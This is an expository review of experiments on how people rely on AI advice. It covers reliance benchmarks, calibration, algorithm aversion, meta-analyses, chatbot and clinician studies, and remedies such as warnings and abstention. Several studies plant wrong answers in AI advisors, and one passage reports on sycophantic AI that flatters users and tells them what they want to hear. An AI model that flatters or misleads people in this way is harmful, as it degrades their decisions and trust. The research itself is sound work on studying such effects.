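Counting lost points, unlike comparing reliance levels directly, shows how much a departure from the "ideal" level lowers the expected score. If the radiologist and the software were equally likely to be right on every scan, any reliance level would give the same expected score, so a departure would lose no points. The points can also reflect the stakes, for instance by counting a missed bleed more heavily than a false alarm.

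### Three experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They did better as the AI gave more help, but the AI alone still beat them in almost every condition. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even a rational user would have gained little by consulting their own judgment. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. It did show that people who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words, though the two groups had similar reliance losses.

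Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from the US law school admission test. People using the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve results further, and the experimenters suspected that the explanations had encouraged over-reliance. The re-analysis confirmed that people relied on the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Choosing poorly which of its answers to accept hurt it far more, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have addressed most of the problem.

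In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others answered before seeing it and then revised. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. But when each group was measured against its own baseline and benchmark, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This supports the suspicion that answering first changes how people treat the advice.

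These results depend on an estimate of the benchmark, which is hard to make when nearly every case is unique. The main analysis treated the frequencies in the observed data as the true probabilities. When no two cases look alike, this assumes that the rational user knows which recommendation is right each time. For the radiologist, that assumption would raise the benchmark from 86 to 90, the number of scans on which at least one of the two was right. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower estimate, and reached the same conclusions.

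### Judging by information or by outcome

A benchmark that includes hindsight would defeat the purpose of grading strategies rather than outcomes, which Fok and Weld recommend. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain, though the day turns out dry.

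Guo and colleagues (2025) assign payoffs to the same choice. A person loses 100 points for being caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. If the chance of rain is 40 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home loses 40 points on average (0.4 × 100) and taking it loses 30 (0.6 × 50). Taking it is the better choice, although it will be unnecessary on six such days out of ten. With these payoffs, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above one in three.

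Even a perfectly rational radiologist would get 14 of the 100 scans wrong. On 10 of those 14, neither recommendation was right. On two more, the radiologist would confidently override correct advice, and on another two they would accept wrong advice after an unsure first reading. Scoring each case separately would classify the two overrides as under-reliance and the two acceptances as over-reliance, although the radiologist had chosen as well as the signals allowed.

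The benchmark of 86 is a fair standard only if the radiologist could know that their confident answers win 8 disagreements out of 10.

Hullman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to experiments. In their view, researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best response, including how the researchers would score it. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 set tasks with a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

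In one hypothetical study, people decide whether to book flights with advice from a model that predicts delays. The researchers tell them the model's accuracy and give a vaguely described confidence score, but do not say how often flights are late. When participants follow wrong predictions, the researchers report over-reliance, though even a perfect reasoner could not have identified the best choice from the information given. Such a study can still show that one display led to more accurate decisions than another, but not that anyone reasoned badly.

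### The limits of calibrated confidence

Designers often show the AI's confidence in each answer to help people judge which answers to trust. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers marked "80 per cent" are right 80 per cent of the time. But software that is right on 80 scans in 100 could show "80 per cent" on every scan and be perfectly calibrated, without helping the radiologist tell which answers are likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on some datasets the AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong.

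An AI's confidence can vary from case to case and still mislead someone who has information of their own. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider a doctor who follows a plausible rule. If the doctor would treat a patient at given levels of their own confidence and the AI's, they would also treat if either were higher. The paper proved that in some situations nobody who follows this rule can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence rises with the true odds.

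An invented set of 200 scans shows how. The software puts the chance of a bleed at either 40 or 60 per cent, and the radiologist's own first view is either doubtful or suspicious. The cells give the number of scans that really show a bleed:

| Radiologist's first view | Software shows 40% | Software shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Suspicious | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| All scans | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

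The bottom row shows that the software is perfectly calibrated. The radiologist's view is informative too, since 35 per cent of the doubtful scans and 65 per cent of the suspicious ones show a bleed. Suppose that missing a bleed is twice as bad as a needless follow-up. Then, as with the umbrella, following up is worthwhile when the chance of a bleed is above one in three. When the radiologist is doubtful, the true rate of bleeds is 40 per cent if the software shows 40 per cent, and 30 per cent if it shows 60. A doubtful radiologist should therefore follow up in the first case and not in the second, though hardly anyone would guess this from the display.

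The reversal can happen when the person has information that the software lacks. Perhaps the radiologist is doubtful because an old scan, which the software did not have, shows the same harmless bright patch. The software's confidence rises the more the patch looks like blood.

This may explain two puzzling results described in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In one study, people tended to do better when the AI's confidence was skewed than when it was calibrated. In another, confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated.

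As a remedy, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the table, the software would show a doubtful radiologist 40 or 30 per cent and a suspicious one 40 or 90. Higher figures would then always mean a higher chance of a bleed, a property they call human-alignment. The software would need the radiologist's view before displaying a figure.

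The evidence for the remedy is modest. In existing data on four tasks, people with AI advice beat the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task with the best alignment, but the tasks differed in many other ways. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could change their guess. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the experimenters had varied alignment by changing which cards people saw, so the groups also differed in what they knew. A fairer test compared the worst-aligned group with one that saw cards selected in the same way but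 had a recalibrated AI, and found a gain of about 2 percentage points.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measured learning by regret, the total payoff a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Let H be the number of confidence levels the person distinguishes, B the number the AI can display, and T the number of decisions. Leaving out constant factors, they proved:

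without alignment, regret in the worst case is at least √(H × B × T)

with perfect alignment, a learner can keep regret down to √(H × T × log T)

B drops out because, with an aligned AI, the person has to learn only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, the AI figure above which to act. With 3 confidence levels and 100 possible AI figures, they learn 3 cut-offs instead of 300 separate combinations. The proofs require that the person finds out the right answer after every decision, but a radiologist who clears a scan may never hear about a bleed they missed.

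*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) examines fixed rules for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them or following the most confident party. It proves that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it practically always defers to the same one. The rule can safely make an exception for another party who is completely certain, because a calibrated party who is certain is never wrong. A hospital could therefore safely let the software decide unless the radiologist is completely certain it is wrong, but if the radiologist could override it at 95 per cent confidence, the two together could do worse than either alone.

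Doing better requires a record of how the two parties' errors overlap, like the counts in the tables above. Automatically assigning each case to the person or the AI doesn't avoid the problem. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the program assigning the cases needs an estimate of where each party is better, which can't be fully accurate if the person relies on information the program doesn't receive.

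Well-calibrated probabilities may also be poor teaching material. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer, before and after practising with an AI that was 94 per cent accurate. One group saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent. Another saw more cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts. When tested later without the AI, only the group shown the cautious probabilities was better calibrated than before. Its average calibration error (0 is perfect) fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, mainly because its judgments had become less extreme. Its accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did, and the test did not measure whether participants could tell when to follow an AI.

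### Decisions without a known right answer

All these calculations need a list of options, a payoff for each result and a right answer that eventually becomes known. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that many real decisions have none of these. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

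The tool was right about the distance, so the usual scoring counts the hiker's reliance on it as appropriate. That is little evidence that the decision was good. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to lift, turned back or asked someone with more experience, and may not have decided whether speed mattered more than shelter. Benk and Sokol call such problems "large-world", as opposed to "small-world" problems, whose possible states and consequences are known. They argue that most of the difficulty in a large-world problem is in working out the goals and options, and that advice from an AI may change what the person wants. They write that Guo and colleagues' framework succeeds "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled".

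Hullman and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They do not claim that people are rational or should imitate Bayesian calculation. They argue that a researcher who calls a decision worse than it should have been must say what it should have been, and must defend any alternative standard as rigorously as the one it replaces. Without a standard, researchers can describe how people decide, but words such as "appropriate" and "biased" have no clear meaning. Benk and Sokol reply that this requirement limits evaluation to tidy problems and excludes the settings of most interest. They would instead judge the process, asking whether the person framed the problem well and chose a suitable strategy. They admit that many people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after the injury, even if the process was sound.

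The two positions conflict less over the head scans than over the hike. Later tests can often settle whether a scan shows a bleed. Disagreement over how much worse a missed bleed is than a false alarm is also manageable, because Guo and colleagues (2025) can calculate the value of information across a family of payoff rules without choosing one. But a radiologist can also order another scan or call a colleague, and a benchmark that allows only two answers gives no credit for doing so. Researchers could add those options if they could estimate their drawbacks and results. Nobody can calculate a rational reliance level for the hiker, who has not yet decided what to aim for, and Benk and Sokol offer no alternative measure.

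## Experiments with ordinary users

Most experiments on advice from machines avoid the hiker's problem by using questions with known answers. Participants are usually students or online workers with no special knowledge of the task. Early results seemed contradictory because people shunned machines in some experiments and preferred them to human advisors in others.

### Aversion and appreciation

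In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people watch a statistical model make forecasts and then asked them to bet on either the model or a human forecaster. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people the same numerical advice but attributed it to either an algorithm or a person. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm.

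The results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the machine err, while Logg and colleagues' participants knew only that the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. People may rely on a machine quite heavily at first, then less once they see its mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

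*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that people were also less willing to use a newer tool, which draws diagrams, after seeing it make more errors. Participants first predicted whether the tool would succeed at various diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid money. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference, although failing at an easy one would seem to be stronger evidence that a tool is unreliable.

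### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports the pooled results as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.8 is a large one.

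People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, someone who cared only about the measured score would have done better to use just the stronger of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team had tested both situations with the same set-up. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. At classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI again 73 and the two together 90. In nearly all the experiments the person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task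 are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

All of these systems are more than three years old, but better AI would not necessarily remove the loss. The loss occurred on tasks where the AI already outperformed people, and current systems outperform most people on many more tasks. The result applies mainly to choices between fixed options. In the few experiments where people wrote or made something, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

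Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference in the meta-analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that this may be because participants had little chance to learn how to interpret them. They reexamined the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment was one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on who had been right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it.

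The combination scored slightly above the better party when people received feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly below it when they did not (g = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger where people also saw explanations, with g at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help only people who can find out which ones accompany wrong answers. However, the figure of 0.30 is based on only 24 results, and experiments that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

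### Feedback and an assistant's track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth the same size. Participants got about half the questions right. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

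The experimenters told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The first two experiments also included an assistant that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the assistant argued against the participant's own answer regardless of its earlier record.

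In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in the second got no feedback. Both experiments used a test question the student felt unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant was therefore always wrong in that test, even if it had been right in all four earlier conversations.

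This table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. For the third experiment, it excludes students who saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

| Assistant's record | Unsure, feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and right, feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right twice | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
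| Wrong four times | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students followed the assistant with the good record far more often. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. (The gap between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be chance.)

It is hard to say that the 67 per cent who gave up a right answer for a wrong one chose badly. By the fifth conversation they had learned that the assistant had been right four times out of four, and that two of their own four confident answers, the two that differed from the assistant's, were wrong. Anyone going by that record would expect the assistant to be right again. Their choice counts as over-reliance only if the experimenter judges the outcome rather than the strategy.

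The 61 per cent result is a clearer failure. Those students had seen the assistant get four questions wrong and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but most still took its advice. Jones and colleagues estimate that guessing would have produced about 40 per cent agreement. On a two-choice question, an advisor who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the listener can pick the other answer, but few of these students seem to have done so.

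Students without feedback could still recognise some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. But resisting a false argument did not make them warier of the assistant in the next conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

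Resistance also depended on confidence. Across the four experiments, people who were 90 per cent confident of their first answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. For people who were 50 per cent confident, the difference was about 1 point. Confidence was a poor safeguard, because 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People who claimed more expertise in a subject did not resist the assistant better.

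The fourth experiment, with online participants, compared the AI with human advisors. In the first conversation, before either had a record, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a human advisor. After the AI had given four right answers, the rate was 90 per cent, which was not a significant rise. After a mixed record, it was 55 per cent. This fits the account of aversion and appreciation in which reliance starts high and falls when people see errors. The high starting point probably reflected more than faith in machines, since the AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' and used more mathematics. In the third experiment, a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" persuaded only 17 per cent of students, compared with 42 per cent for a conversation.

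### A chatbot that was right half the time

Jones and colleagues required participants to talk to the assistant, but in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to consult one. Their three experiments and a small additional sample included 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions from a test in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. The obvious answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

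Most participants had a chatbot beside the question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short rationale. The table shows the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly in the first and third experiments, whether or not they opened the chatbot.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
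|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer as their own without thinking it through.

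The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants to answer first without the chatbot, so the figure includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. More than half of the answers in the group without a chatbot were wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent. The chatbot was right about half the time, so their accuracy averaged about 51 per cent across all the questions, 5 points above the group without it. Confidence therefore rose about twice as much as accuracy, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

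The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They did worse both with and without help, but their accuracy still rose and fell with the chatbot's.

In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. It also followed slightly more of the right ones (92 per cent against 88), so people became more selective, not just more suspicious. Because the chatbot's errors came at random, feedback could show only that it made mistakes and was worth checking, not which questions it would get wrong. Even so, when the advice was wrong, this group scored far below the 64 per cent it achieved on a question without the chatbot.

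Shaw and Nave always combined rewards with feedback, so their experiment cannot show which mattered. Jones and colleagues found a large effect of feedback without any payment for accuracy. Payment by itself seems to do less. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one of their five experiments, people without the AI answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 10 per cent for people who could consult it. When each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, the figures were 33 and 17 per cent. With or without the payments, people with the AI said "I don't know" on only 1 or 2 per cent of questions.

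In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Many earlier studies found a weaker link between trust questionnaires and behaviour. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

### Remedies

A remedy can reduce acceptance of wrong advice by helping people recognise it, or by making them accept less advice, right or wrong. A general reduction is useful only if people were relying on the system too much overall, so a fair test must also measure how often they accept right advice.

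Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three remedies in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They had 400 people answer logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered, saw a language model's advice, which might be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw a disclaimer urging them to verify the advice. Another saw the advice with its most uncertain words highlighted. A third saw advice that implied an answer without stating it, and had to work the answer out.

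The remedies reduced over-reliance, but they mostly reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer made people's reliance more appropriate overall, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect. People who had to work out the advice were better at sticking with their own answer when it was better, but they took much longer. Participants tended to gain more confidence after choosing wrongly between their own answer and the model's than after choosing well.

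#### Explanations and sources

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to plausible but false answers from AI. They report that explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while visible inconsistencies and cited sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones. They argue that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

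Telling people where a system tends to fail also looks promising. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains. The descriptions gave people a reason to doubt particular answers, which a general explanation of the AI's reasoning may not do.

#### Forced deliberation

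Some designers try to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by delaying it or by withholding a direct recommendation. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Is That Clear?* that such methods reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, although users liked them less. A milder method is to ask users for their own answer before showing them the advice. In Guo and colleagues' re-analysis, this improved only the overall rate of reliance, not users' choice of when to rely on the advice. Jones and colleagues' participants also all answered first, and the assistant still changed most of their minds when they were unsure.

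Convenience can have the opposite effect. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or arranging a dinner. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement stated in the task. When the assistant first asked two questions about the person's preferences, people spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour.

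#### Stated uncertainty

An AI can also express doubt in words, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". According to Zheng and colleagues, earlier work found that such first-person doubt can make people less likely to rely on an answer. This is useful only if the AI expresses doubt more often about wrong answers than right ones. Otherwise it lowers acceptance of all advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a better-targeted version, in which researchers matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between the model's perceived and actual accuracy.

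#### Warnings

General warnings that AI can make mistakes are the easiest remedy for a company to adopt, but Blanchard and colleagues found that they had the weakest and most mixed effects. Jones and colleagues warned participants in the instructions that "The advisor may not always be correct", but those without feedback still followed an assistant that had been wrong every time.

People may accept a warning as true and still not act on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with AI that tells users what they want to hear. Labels changed what people thought of the AI, but none made them less susceptible to its advice. One suggested reason is that people readily believe flattery works on others but not on themselves. In Jones and colleagues' transcripts, an assistant that flattered the participant in its first message was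 more likely to win the argument. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

#### Abstention

Finally, a system can decline to answer when its advice is likely to be poor. This removes some wrong advice, but it may change how people treat the advice that remains. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group's AI advised on all eight. The other group's AI showed "No advice available" on two, and participants read in the instructions that it gave advice only when its input would be beneficial.

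Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, those whose AI had abstained accepted 53 per cent of this advice, while those whose AI had always advised accepted 38 per cent. Everyone else accepted slightly less of the advice if their AI had abstained (68 per cent against 73), but this difference could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgment, and that abstention gives them a rest.

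The AI in this experiment always gave sound advice and abstained at random, so the results cannot show whether abstention helps people reject wrong advice. If a real system abstained on only some of its mistakes, confident users might even accept more of the remaining mistakes.

### Planted errors, small stakes and untrained users

Experimenters plant errors so that they have enough to study. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, Zheng and colleagues' assistant two times out of three, and Marcoccia and colleagues' AI almost always. Current systems make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried newer models on some of their film questions, all the models failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

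The error rate matters because the same habit can be harmful with one system and sensible with another. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people scored 71.0 per cent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 when it was wrong. If they used it in the same way whatever its accuracy, their expected score would be:

score = 31.5 + 39.5 × (share of questions the chatbot gets right)

If the chatbot were right on only about 36 per cent of questions, people would match the 45.8 per cent that others scored without it. If it were right on 95 per cent, they would score about 69 per cent, while someone who always followed it would score 95 per cent. Most of the loss would then come from not using the chatbot, and a remedy that made people take less advice would increase that loss.

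People might behave differently when mistakes are rare. They may stop looking for them and so accept a larger share of the few that occur. An experiment with seven questions or five conversations cannot show how people behave after months of mostly good advice.

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment, without planted errors, in which members of the public used language models to work through ten medical scenarios. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did by themselves, and no more often than people who used their ordinary sources of information. Good advice can evidently be lost in the conversation between user and model, and more accurate models alone might not solve this problem.

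The stakes in these experiments were also small. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy, Shaw and Nave paid 20 cents an answer in one condition, and bad decisions had no lasting consequences for participants. People might check more carefully if a mistake could harm their savings or health, but Marcoccia and colleagues' payments had only a modest effect, which is a reason not to assume so.

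The participants differ from professionals in ways that affect how much they rely on advice. When Wolczynski and colleagues' AI always gave advice, people who considered themselves skilled accepted 38 per cent of it and the others accepted 73 per cent, though all of it was sound. A doctor with years of training may therefore be more likely than a student to reject good advice.

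## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Expertise gives people something to check advice against, so a doctor should be harder to mislead than a student. It can also make people overconfident, like the professional forecasters who lost accuracy by discounting an algorithm's advice. In experiments, doctors have both followed wrong advice and failed to use much of the correct advice they got, though experience gives some protection against wrong advice, at least in reading images.

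### Wrong suggestions on medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table combines their results with the group sizes in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA.

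| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average got over half of the 12 wrong. It is unclear how many of these errors the AI caused, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and there is no record of how the radiologists would have rated the 12 by themselves. The fall from 80 to 20 per cent therefore includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the benefit of correct ones.

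A smaller experiment did compare the same readers with and without AI. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The AI made its mistakes naturally; the researchers didn't plant them. When it missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the same cases unaided. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely.

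The AI's false alarms did not cause the same harm. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy cases that the AI had marked, up from 21 per cent unaided. One possible reason is that the tool gave each mark a score, and a low score reassured readers who were already suspicious. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did after seeing marks that scored no higher than 35 out of 100.

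*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that an AI's false alarms swayed some readers of brain scans. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 7 of 30 readings with the AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Experience seems to have protected readers from this effect, but each group had only three readers.

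Doctors can also read an image correctly and still act on bad advice, an error that an experiment would miss if it scored only the reading. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with breast-imaging residents (doctors in specialist training). When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but residents still assigned the right BI-RADS category, they chose the management implied by the wrong estimate 19.4 per cent of the time.

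### Wrong advice from language models

A language model gives reasons in fluent prose, which may be harder to resist than a category on a screen. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half had access to error-free recommendations, while for the other half the experimenters deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

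Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Both averages include the three cases in which neither group saw errors. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. No group worked without the AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

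A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them saw only ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The other half also saw its accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an average rating from three different language models with a matching coloured traffic light. This second group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial did not test the traffic light separately from the benchmark figure, and the light may work better on planted errors than on real ones, because other models may make the same real mistake and their ratings would then produce a green light.

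In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, with its mistakes uncorrected, in one of three formats.

| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
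|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it came with reasoning as when it was a bare diagnosis. Some of the apparent benefit may also have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right most often when it gave step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning still showed a benefit in a statistical model that adjusted for the accuracy of the advice, but it had no significant effect when the researchers kept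 only the cases in which the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

The advice doesn't account for all of the 80 per cent for ranked lists either. The radiologists answered only once, after seeing the advice, and some would have made the same mistake without it.

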